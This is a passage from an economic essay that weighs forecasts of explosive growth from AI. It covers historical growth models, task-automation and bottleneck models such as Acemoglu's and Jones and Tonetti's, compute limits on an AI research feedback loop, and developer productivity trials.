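Roodman replied under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested too narrow a claim. If the growth rate of output $Y$ is written as $sY^B$, ordinary exponential growth has $B=0$ and Kremer's version has $B=1$. Garfinkel argues mainly against $B=1$, but any $B$ above zero eventually gives an explosion. Roodman estimates that $B$ is about 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before.

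He conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes, but thought there was a significant chance that all the episodes are behind us. The economic historian Brad DeLong uses the statistician Cosma Shalizi's phrase for this idea as the title of DeLong (2017), *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*. On that view, the great break in growth came after 1750.

Past growth can be extrapolated even if it came in distinct episodes rather than along a smooth curve. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson treated history as a series of eras, each growing much faster than the last, and concluded that the next era's economy might double in days or weeks. Sceptics who believe that growth rises in steps have to explain why there won't be another. But with only farming and industry as clear examples, we can infer almost nothing about when another step would come, and the record gives no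 particular reason to expect one before 2050.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The loop broke at its third step. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated, but it no longer made more of them. Davidson argues that this explains why growth per person in the leading economies has been flat since about 1900, when the old pattern would have had it rising. (World population growth kept climbing until 1968, since poorer countries went through the transition later.)

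Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson thinks this is probably not the main cause. In several standard growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output, even though ideas were getting harder to find. In the same models, the fall in births would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been easier to find. He remains unsure. A new supply of workers could restart the loop if falling births ended it, but might not be enough if the cause was the difficulty of finding ideas.

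The broken loop explains why growth stopped rising, but not why it then stayed near 2% for so long, which economists have found surprisingly hard to explain. In most models that try to explain technological progress, growth is constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. If the parameter is slightly higher, growth rises towards infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth falls to zero.

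Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to semi-endogenous growth models, a family of explanations in which progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates and an ever larger research workforce makes up for it. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while growth per person has only held steady. If these models explain why, the 2% growth rate depended on a rising number of researchers and is not a natural speed for a modern economy. That rise will be hard to keep up as population growth slows. One rival model, published by Pietro Peretto in 2020, gets constant growth from market forces, because new firms keep diluting the research effort. But it implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with the market concentration we see.

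So steady 2% growth in the past is a weaker guide to the future than it looks. If growth departs from that rate, it will most likely slow, and Liu and McKibbin found that most long-run forecasts predict a slowdown. AI that only replaced the missing researchers would keep growth at 2%.

### Workers that output can buy

AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of workers. Davidson imagines that Google announces robots able to do any job more cheaply than a person. An economy could then use extra output to build more workers, who would produce more ideas, which would raise output again. This would restart the feedback loop that operated before 1880, without the twenty years it takes to raise a child.

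Ordinary machines need people to use them, so if a country keeps making laptops, it eventually runs out of users and one more laptop adds nothing to output. In Davidson's scenario, the economy can also produce AI to use the laptops.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the argument precise. Suppose that output is $AK^{\beta}$, where $K$ stands for everything that investment can increase and $\beta$ measures how strongly output responds to it. Technology $A$ improves with research spending, but each improvement makes the next one harder. They use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that, in the long run, doubling research effort raises US productivity by a factor of about $2^{0.32}$, or 1.25. Growth accelerates if

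$$\beta+0.32>1$$

which means that $\beta$ must be above 0.68.

In today's economy, investment can increase the number of machines and buildings but not the number of people. If capital accounts for about 30% of production, the sum is only 0.62 and growth doesn't accelerate. If AI can do all the work, investment can increase labour too. Doubling every machine and every worker should then roughly double output, because a copy of a factory with a copy of its staff makes as much as the original. That puts $\beta$ at 1 and the sum at 1.32. Doubling all the inputs, including research, multiplies output by 2 through the extra factories and workers and by 1.25 through better technology, or 2.5 in total. The larger economy can then invest more, so each round of growth is faster than the last.

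This is the strongest part of the case, because it holds by some margin even after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Its weakness is the assumption that investment can increase everything that matters for growth. Land is the obvious exception. Some economists also think that institutions, such as secure property rights, drive growth more fundamentally than the number of workers does. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that anyone who believes this should be less sure that adding workers will produce explosive growth.

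Their second argument needs no new technology. It is a fuller version of the chip calculation that Besiroglu later gave at Stanford, and it also assumes software as efficient as a brain. They put the hardware for each digital worker at about $15,000 in 2023 prices. An economy that saved 20% of its output could then add digital workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. The estimate is shaky because explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, which is within the range of serious estimates. However, hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

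### The objections and the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu then assess how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth. On their scale, "unlikely" means 10% to 33% and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

| Objection | Their reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The incentives to use it are huge, and limits would have to last and cover the whole world | 10–33% |
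| Land, energy or other inputs will run short | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and built-up land more than 60-fold | 10–33% |
| Automation will be slow | Even a slow transition should take 30 to 40 years, and the last tasks add the most output | 10–33% |
| AI will be too unreliable or hard to control | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, with few ways to work around them | 10–33% |
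| Statistics will miss the growth | Official estimates have shown little systematic bias | 10–33% |
| Research will prove harder than expected | Digital workers could multiply quickly even without new technology | 1–10% |
| People will prefer goods and services made by people | Output could still rise 1,000-fold if they insist on this for 5% to 10% of tasks | 1–10% |
| Electricity, cars and computers did not speed up growth | None of them let investment increase the supply of labour | 1–10% |
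| Physical limits will stop it | These limits are still very far away | 1–10% |

The two outside views differ on whether AI should be compared with earlier technologies. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a typical new technology has very little chance of causing explosive growth, and they don't expect it even from cheap fusion power. They think AI is different because labour is the one major input that investment can't currently increase. Their argument is persuasive if AI replaces people across nearly the whole economy. If it falls well short of that, AI is more like electricity and computers, whose record counts against explosive growth.

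On regulation, they point to England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and the country repealed the bans by the 1840s. But the bans were meant to stop other countries from using the machines. The example doesn't show that a government would fail if it tried to slow AI at home, which is a different problem.

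They also work out a historical argument against their own view. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the age of farming, with one serious obstacle along the way, when population stopped responding to output. If obstacles keep appearing at about that rate, the chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold is 40%. They lower this estimate because they can't find a specific resource that is close to running out. One example is very little to base a rate on, but failing to identify the next obstacle is also weak evidence that there won't be one, since probably nobody in 1800 would have named falling birth rates.

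Each of the nine objections looks unlikely to hold on its own, but if they were independent and each had the middle value of its probability range, the chance that none of them held would be only about 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu reach roughly even odds of explosive growth because they think the objections are correlated. If a large population of capable AI systems is good at solving problems in general, it will probably get around several obstacles, and if not, several may hold at once. That is reasonable, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on a judgement about how useful a great deal of extra intelligence would be. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low, given AI that can do most or all tasks. Davidson puts the chance that the robot scenario leads to explosive growth at more than one in three.

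The even odds are also easy to misquote because Erdil and Besiroglu state them in two ways. In their introduction, they give even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. In their discussion, they give even odds of explosive growth if AGI arrives this century, and add that they don't argue for the unconditional version. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Explosive Growth from AI*, gives the odds as "perhaps slightly better than even". Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 70% and accepts the conditional odds should put the chance of explosive growth through this route at 35% rather than 50%. None of these figures is for 2050.

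## From automated tasks to economic growth

The historical case for explosive growth depends on AI replacing people across nearly the whole economy. To study what happens when AI replaces people in only part of the economy, economists treat production as a long list of tasks, such as laying a pipe or checking an invoice. People do some of these tasks and machines do the rest. Acemoglu's forecast of less than 1% in a decade and Korinek and Suh's 18% a year both come from models of this type, so the difference can be traced to a few assumptions.

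### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's model is elaborate, but its forecast comes down to one multiplication. As *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, the gain in TFP is the share of the economy that AI affects times the average cost saving there. The inputs are:

1. AI can help with about 20% of tasks.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those. That makes 4.6% of all tasks, or about 5% in the summary by MIT Sloan.
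3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.

$$0.20\times0.23\times0.154\approx0.0071$$

The reasoning from automated tasks to economic growth uses a version of Hulten's theorem. If a country spends 5% of its resources on paperwork and learns to do the same paperwork with 15% fewer resources, it frees 0.75% of its total resources for other things. The rule works well for small changes.

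The 0.71% is from the April 2024 draft of *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. The 0.66% in the later working paper implies a total cost saving of about 14% if the first two inputs stayed the same. Both TFP estimates are upper limits. Acemoglu argues that the early evidence on cost savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the productivity gain at roughly 0.05% a year, which presumably allows for these harder tasks, and the GDP gain at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when production gets cheaper.

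The 20% figure is out of date because language models have improved a great deal since 2023. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the model Claude Opus 4.5 outperforms every human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. An exam is much easier than a job, but a list of exposed tasks drawn up in 2023 is now almost certainly too short. Arnon's projection for 2035 is about twice Acemoglu's because Arnon takes the exposed share and the cost savings from more recent studies.

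The 23% is also doubtful. Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) and applied it to AI in general. *AI and Scale* (2026) offers a newer model of computer vision. Training a vision system costs about as much for a small firm as for a large one, so large firms automate first. The model projects that by 2035 automation will have reached 23% of firms, which will employ 60% of workers. The matching 23% is a coincidence. The 60% suggests that Acemoglu's number is low, but it can't simply replace that number, because a firm that automates some of its visual checks still leaves other tasks to people.

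The cost saving per task is harder to judge. Better AI should increase it, but Acemoglu argues that AI is likely to save less on harder tasks.

Suppose all three of Acemoglu's inputs are too low. If AI can help with 40% of tasks, firms use it for 60% of those and the total saving is 30%, the gain is about 7% over ten years. That is ten times his estimate, but still only 0.7 percentage points a year. According to Jones and Tonetti, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached about the same number when they reran his calculation with other inputs.

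This formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI did every task in the economy at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 100% (1 × 1), although output would have no limit. So Acemoglu's method suits a decade in which AI changes a small part of the economy. For larger changes, we need to know how the automated tasks depend on the others.

### What happens when half the tasks become free

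Ten specialists build sheds, one shed at a time. Each does one of ten stages, which takes an hour, and can't start until the previous stage is finished, so a shed takes ten hours.

Now a machine makes five of the stages instant and free. The other five still take an hour each, so a shed takes five hours and output doubles. If the five displaced specialists retrain and join the remaining five, each remaining stage has two workers and takes half an hour. A shed then takes two and a half hours, and output is four times its old level.

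If the machine does nine of the ten stages, a shed takes one hour and output rises tenfold. If all ten people then share the last stage, that stage takes six minutes and output rises to a hundred times its original level.

A stage that stays slow like this is a bottleneck task, which some economists call a weak link. How much it holds back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, a number for how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, the scarce tasks limit the whole. The sheds follow exactly the arithmetic of an elasticity of 0.5. In general, if a share $s$ of the economy's tasks becomes free, output rises by a factor of

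$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\ \text{if labour stays put,}\qquad \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}\ \text{if it moves to the remaining tasks.}$$

At 0.5 these become $1/(1-s)$ and $1/(1-s)^2$.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, labour stays | σ = 0.5, labour moves | σ = 0.3, labour stays | σ = 0.3, labour moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
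| 75% | 4 | 16 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

All of these are upper limits, since real machines cost something to run and take time.

Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. Automating the first of the shed's ten stages raises output by 11%, or by 23% if the displaced specialist helps with the other stages. Automating the ninth doubles output, or quadruples it if all the displaced specialists help with the remaining stage. Once the tenth is automated, human work no longer limits output.

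People who expect slow growth can point to the top of the table, and people who expect explosive growth to the bottom. An economy that has automated half its tasks has gained surprisingly little, even if AI does that half very well. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

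### Baumol's cost disease

Once nine of the ten stages of making a shed are instant, better machines for those nine add nothing. All the cost of a shed is then in the tenth stage, and output can grow only as fast as people get better at it. The economist William Baumol described this problem, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but the players' wages have to keep up with factory wages, so concerts become expensive relative to manufactured goods. As productivity rises in some activities, spending shifts towards those where it doesn't, which slows growth across the economy.

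Computers are the best evidence that information technology does not easily replace other inputs. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent heavily on it and its share of income would have risen sharply. Instead, the share going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as an elasticity below 1 predicts.

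Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so by the same reasoning, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3.

Automating all cognitive work would raise GDP more, though perhaps less than people expect. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP and that machines do all of it with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by 18%. Conversable Economist reports a 19% gain from a later article by Jones, in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% at an elasticity of 0.2.

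These calculations make the strong assumption that displaced workers stay idle. If every displaced office worker took one of the remaining jobs and did it as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48% instead of 18%. Many of them could not do that quickly, so the gain in the first years would probably fall between the two figures. Even a 48% gain would be a one-off level effect, equal to about twenty years of ordinary growth.

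### Jones and Tonetti's model

Erdil and Besiroglu complained in 2023 that people who cite bottlenecks rarely say how much growth the bottlenecks would prevent. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti have now estimated this amount.

In the model, machines and people can fully replace each other within any one task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The model sets the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.3. This value is based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and on the fact that the elasticity across tasks must be lower in the model than the one between capital and labour.

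They first use the model to explain past growth. When a machine becomes just cheap enough to replace a worker, the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving at the same rate, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023.

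To get these numbers, they needed to know how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, but no such data existed. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one. It estimated that 33% of tasks were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that firms automated an average of 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

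The ChatGPT estimates of the rate of automation are the shakiest part of the paper, and Jones and Tonetti warned in their January 2026 version that these were the "weak link" in their results. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the lower limit on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

To project future growth, the model also includes research. A fixed share of output funds research, which improves the machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which funds more research. The projections use two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the "historical patterns" case, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. In the "computer" case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

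The numbers have changed with each version. The last two rows come from the March 2026 paper and from Jones's slides of May 2026:

| Version | Historical patterns: income above trend in 2040 | Historical patterns: income above trend in 2060 | Computer case: growth in 2040 | Computer case: income in 2050, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | not included | not included |
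| March | 3% | 13% | 9.6% | 7.4 times |
| May | 4% | 15% | 13.0% | 23.5 times |

If AI follows historical patterns, people in 2050 would notice little change, and growth would reach only 2.5% by 2075. Jones and Tonetti also model three long-run outcomes, in which machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks for ever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for about 75 years. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports from a talk by the two economists that an explosion would therefore not be visible before the end of the century, and that even with full automation, income would take about two centuries to become infinite.

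In the computer case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These runs begin in 2020, with growth already at 4.2% a year. US growth has not settled near that rate since, so the acceleration they assume has not happened yet. If it began now, income on the same path would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

The slow case is much closer to explosive growth than it looks. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number $\Phi$. Above 1, growth explodes, and below 1 it settles at a steady rate. It is roughly

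$$\Phi\approx\frac{0.5\%+\dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3\%}$$

where $x$ is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is how fast people get better at their tasks, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With $x$ at its historical 1.7%, $\Phi$ comes out near 1, and their full calculation gives 0.95. At 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but the economy would take a very long time to get there. In the computer case $\Phi$ is about 2.

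Because this value is so close to 1, the long-run result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the formula would give 1.3 and growth would explode. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive, because even a loop with $\Phi$ somewhat above 1 starts slowly.

### Coey's objections

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it will change any AI optimist's mind. He wrote in response to the January version, before the paper included the computer case, and noted that an economist of ten years ago would have recognised all of its building blocks. His objections are:

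- **Innovation has a direction.** In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, whoever solves a bottleneck can earn a fortune, so research should concentrate there.
- **AI can be a worker.** In software engineering, AI is starting to resemble a digital employee. Coey suggests adding digital labour to the model as a third input, which would grow with investment in AI and so ease the shortage of people.
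- **People and AI often do a task together.** The model assigns each task to either people or machines. If AI also makes people faster at the bottleneck tasks, those tasks slow growth less.
- **The past may be a poor guide to research.** The model assumes that research responds to effort and to existing knowledge as it did before AI. AI could make research more productive. The model also lumps all ideas together, so it can't represent AI that improves AI.

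The first objection seems the strongest, since inventors tend to work on whatever is scarcest. When the flying shuttle sped up weaving in eighteenth-century Britain, yarn ran short, and within a few decades inventors had built machines to spin it. But some bottlenecks persist despite well-funded research. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years since DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a robot-car race in 2005.

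Machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely at a task, so a digital worker differs from other machines only if it can do the tasks they now do badly. If it can, the model produces fast growth without any new input. The two sides therefore mainly disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the hard tasks, which no growth model can settle.

Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build, and he does not quantify any of his objections. But the computer case, which Jones and Tonetti published later the same month, shows roughly how much faster machines would have to improve to change the forecast for 2050.

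Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that answers Jones, predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30% by 2040. By about 2030, AI would outperform people at every task that growth requires, including rewiring a building. The post argues that the elasticity would then stop mattering, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy.

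That last step is too quick, because an elasticity below 1 makes any scarce input a bottleneck, whether labour or electricity. The date for robots is also weakly supported. It relies on two research papers on robot dexterity and the assumption that AI's rapid progress at computer tasks will carry over to physical ones. But the post is right that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show any effect of recent AI.

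### Models that assume full automation

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do more complex tasks. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually can do all of it, but if there are always more complex tasks, people always have some work left.

In the model's main AGI scenario, task complexity has a maximum, which machines reach within 20 years. In a more aggressive scenario, they reach it within five. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's own summary, these dates match the upper and lower ends of Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI. The model therefore takes its dates for full automation from one expert, whose forecast about radiologists failed, rather than predicting them.

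Once machines do every task, the elasticity of substitution no longer affects growth, because no human tasks remain to slow it, so the elasticity doesn't appear in the formula for the 18%. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines take over every task, output depends only on capital and growth explodes.

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), calculates the pace of automation instead of assuming it. In the model, investors decide how much to spend on computing power. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power. Adjustment costs limit how fast investors can build, and research gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Under the default settings, growth reaches about 30% a year by 2035.

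The step from computing to tasks is the most uncertain, because nobody knows how much computing it would take to automate the hardest human work. No AI has done that work, so we can't estimate the amount from past data. Users can change this and other settings in an online version. Even Erdil, the lead author, expects such growth to take longer than in the default run, so that run is better read as showing what follows from its assumptions.

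### The pace of automation near the end

In the bottleneck formula, growth depends on the fraction of people's *remaining* tasks that machines take over each year. If that fraction stays at the historical 1.7%, automation adds about 3.5% a year at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.5% at 0.3. This contribution never rises, because machines take over fewer tasks each year as fewer remain. People would still do about 12% of tasks in 2050, compared with 19% in 2023.

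Suppose instead that people do 20% of tasks and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks every year. At an elasticity of 0.5, growth from automation starts at up to 11% a year, then rises to as much as 23% when people have 10% of tasks left and 56% when they have 5% left. Growth speeds up even though the pace of automation is constant, because each step removes a larger share of the tasks that still limit output.

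So forecasters who expect the share of tasks done by people to shrink by a constant proportion predict steady growth, while those who expect it to fall steadily to zero predict explosive growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 12% of people's remaining tasks every year, seven times the historical rate. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would require 17%, ten times the historical rate. These figures also assume enough machines to do all the newly automated work, which requires a great deal of physical investment.

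Acemoglu's forecast is instead low because he expects AI to take over only 4.6% of tasks in ten years. Even if AI did all of those for free, and the displaced workers moved to other tasks, output would rise by only about 10% at an elasticity of 0.5. His forecast would stay low at any plausible elasticity because AI does so few tasks.

Explosive growth could happen before 2050 even if people keep some tasks permanently. In Jones and Tonetti's data for 2023, people do 19% of tasks and earn 58% of income. If perfect machines took over all but 3% of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output per person would be about 18 times today's. That leaves room for 17 years of growth at 18% before Baumol's cost disease slows it. The tasks people keep would eventually end explosive growth, but only slow automation of the other tasks, or a shortage of machines to do them, could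 prevent it before 2050.

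## AI systems that do AI research

How quickly machines take over people's remaining tasks depends partly on how fast AI improves. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving it, but AI systems now do a growing share. This creates a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software then does more AI research. In scenarios such as AI 2027, this loop takes AI from today's level to superintelligence within a few years. Sceptics expect the loop to run short of good ideas, computing power or data before it gets that far.

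### How research effort becomes progress

Economists describe discovery with an idea production function, which relates the rate of new discoveries to research effort and existing knowledge:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology. For AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.
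- $dA/dt$ is how fast that level rises.
- $R$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- $\delta$ is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is 0.7, they make only 1.6 times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- $\phi$ measures how past discoveries affect the next ones. If it is zero, they make no difference. If it is positive, existing knowledge helps researchers find more, and if it is negative, the easy discoveries have gone and the rest take longer.

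The growth rate of technology is $\delta R^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$. When $\phi$ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that this happens in practice. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in agriculture and elsewhere. Studies of software, including AI, also put $\phi$ below 1, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

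### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose AI can do everything a human AI researcher does. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\lambda+\phi}$$

and each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-\lambda-\phi}$ times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $\lambda+\phi$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

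With $\lambda=1$ and $\phi=0.5$, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With $\lambda=0.7$ and $\phi=0$, each takes 23% longer. If the first doubling takes a year in every case, ten doublings, or a roughly 1,000-fold improvement, take:

| | AI researchers that multiply with $A$ | A fixed team of people |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, φ = 0.5 | 3.3 years | 75 years |
| λ = 0.7, φ = 0 | 30 years | 1,023 years |

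The top left case is hyperbolic growth, as in Kremer's model, and would reach infinity in about 3.4 years. In the bottom row, AI researchers can't make progress accelerate, but they still get through ten doublings over 30 times as fast as a fixed team would, so a feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth can still matter a great deal by 2050.

Researchers can judge which case is closer to reality from the ratio $\lambda/(1-\phi)$, without knowing $\lambda$ and $\phi$ separately. As long as $\phi$ is below 1, the condition $\lambda+\phi>1$ is the same as $\lambda/(1-\phi)>1$. While progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of about 1, on the border between the two cases.

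The ratio is 2 in one worked case and 0.7 in the other, and published estimates of past progress vary about as widely. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improved only 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, which would lower the ratio to 0.83. Another is that it improved tenfold a year across all stages of development, which would raise the ratio to 2.1. We therefore can't determine from the historical record whether a fully automated loop would accelerate.

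The equation also assumes that AI can already do the whole job, that every kind of research effort is interchangeable, and that $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes the first assumption. In its model, better technology produces more AI research from each unit of computing and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out the main objection to the idea that software could improve itself explosively, which is that a shortage of computing for training or experiments could hold back the loop.

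### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If AI makes thinking abundant while computing stays scarce, experiments will limit how fast research advances.

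Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this does to the loop. They kept the number of chips fixed and asked when algorithms would still improve explosively. The answer depends on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\phi+\lambda>1$ |
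| Exactly 1 | $\phi+\lambda(1-\gamma)>1$, where $\gamma$ is computing's share of research costs |
| Below 1 | $\phi>1$ |

The last condition is very demanding. If $\phi$ were above 1, progress could explode even with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even an elasticity of 1 would stop the acceleration in the faster of the two worked cases. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. Weighting $\lambda=1$ by that share and adding $\phi=0.5$ gives 0.83 instead of 1.5, so each doubling takes 12% longer than the last instead of 29% less time.

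However, computing would stop the loop early only if the elasticity were well below 1. Suppose labour starts as a third of research costs and then becomes free and unlimited. By the formula for free tasks in the previous section, research effort could then rise by at most 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, but 38-fold at 0.9.

More or better researchers could plausibly make up for limits on large experiments, because they can design experiments carefully, discard bad ideas before testing them and learn from small runs. But it is also plausible that those limits would still slow progress, because someone eventually has to check that an idea works at full scale, and reasoning can't replace that check.

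Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared the amount of computing per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. If firms buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to labour, the two are good substitutes.

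The first version measures computing in raw operations. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, and firms responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on it. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, well above 1. The second version counts the experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet firms spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests they had no good alternative. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

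Neither number deserves much confidence. The dataset has 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

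The computing power available for the final training run may also limit progress. Some evidence suggests that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms are useless without a bigger training run. AI would then stop improving if companies got no more chips, however clever the AI researchers were. But companies may have found this kind of improvement because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. In that case, past progress would understate what researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

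### Trials and surveys of developers

In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI speeds up programming. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

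The trial tested tools that are now well out of date, on projects where AI had the least to add because the developers already knew them well. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, developers tended to hold back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, because random assignment might have made them do those tasks without it (METR, February 2026). The most active users of AI were probably missing as well. METR therefore considers its new estimate a likely lower bound on the benefit. It also paid participants $50 an hour, down from $150, which may have put some developers off.

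That leaves surveys, whose results have risen quickly. In a METR survey of technical workers published in May 2026, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview reported about 4 times. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack in October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

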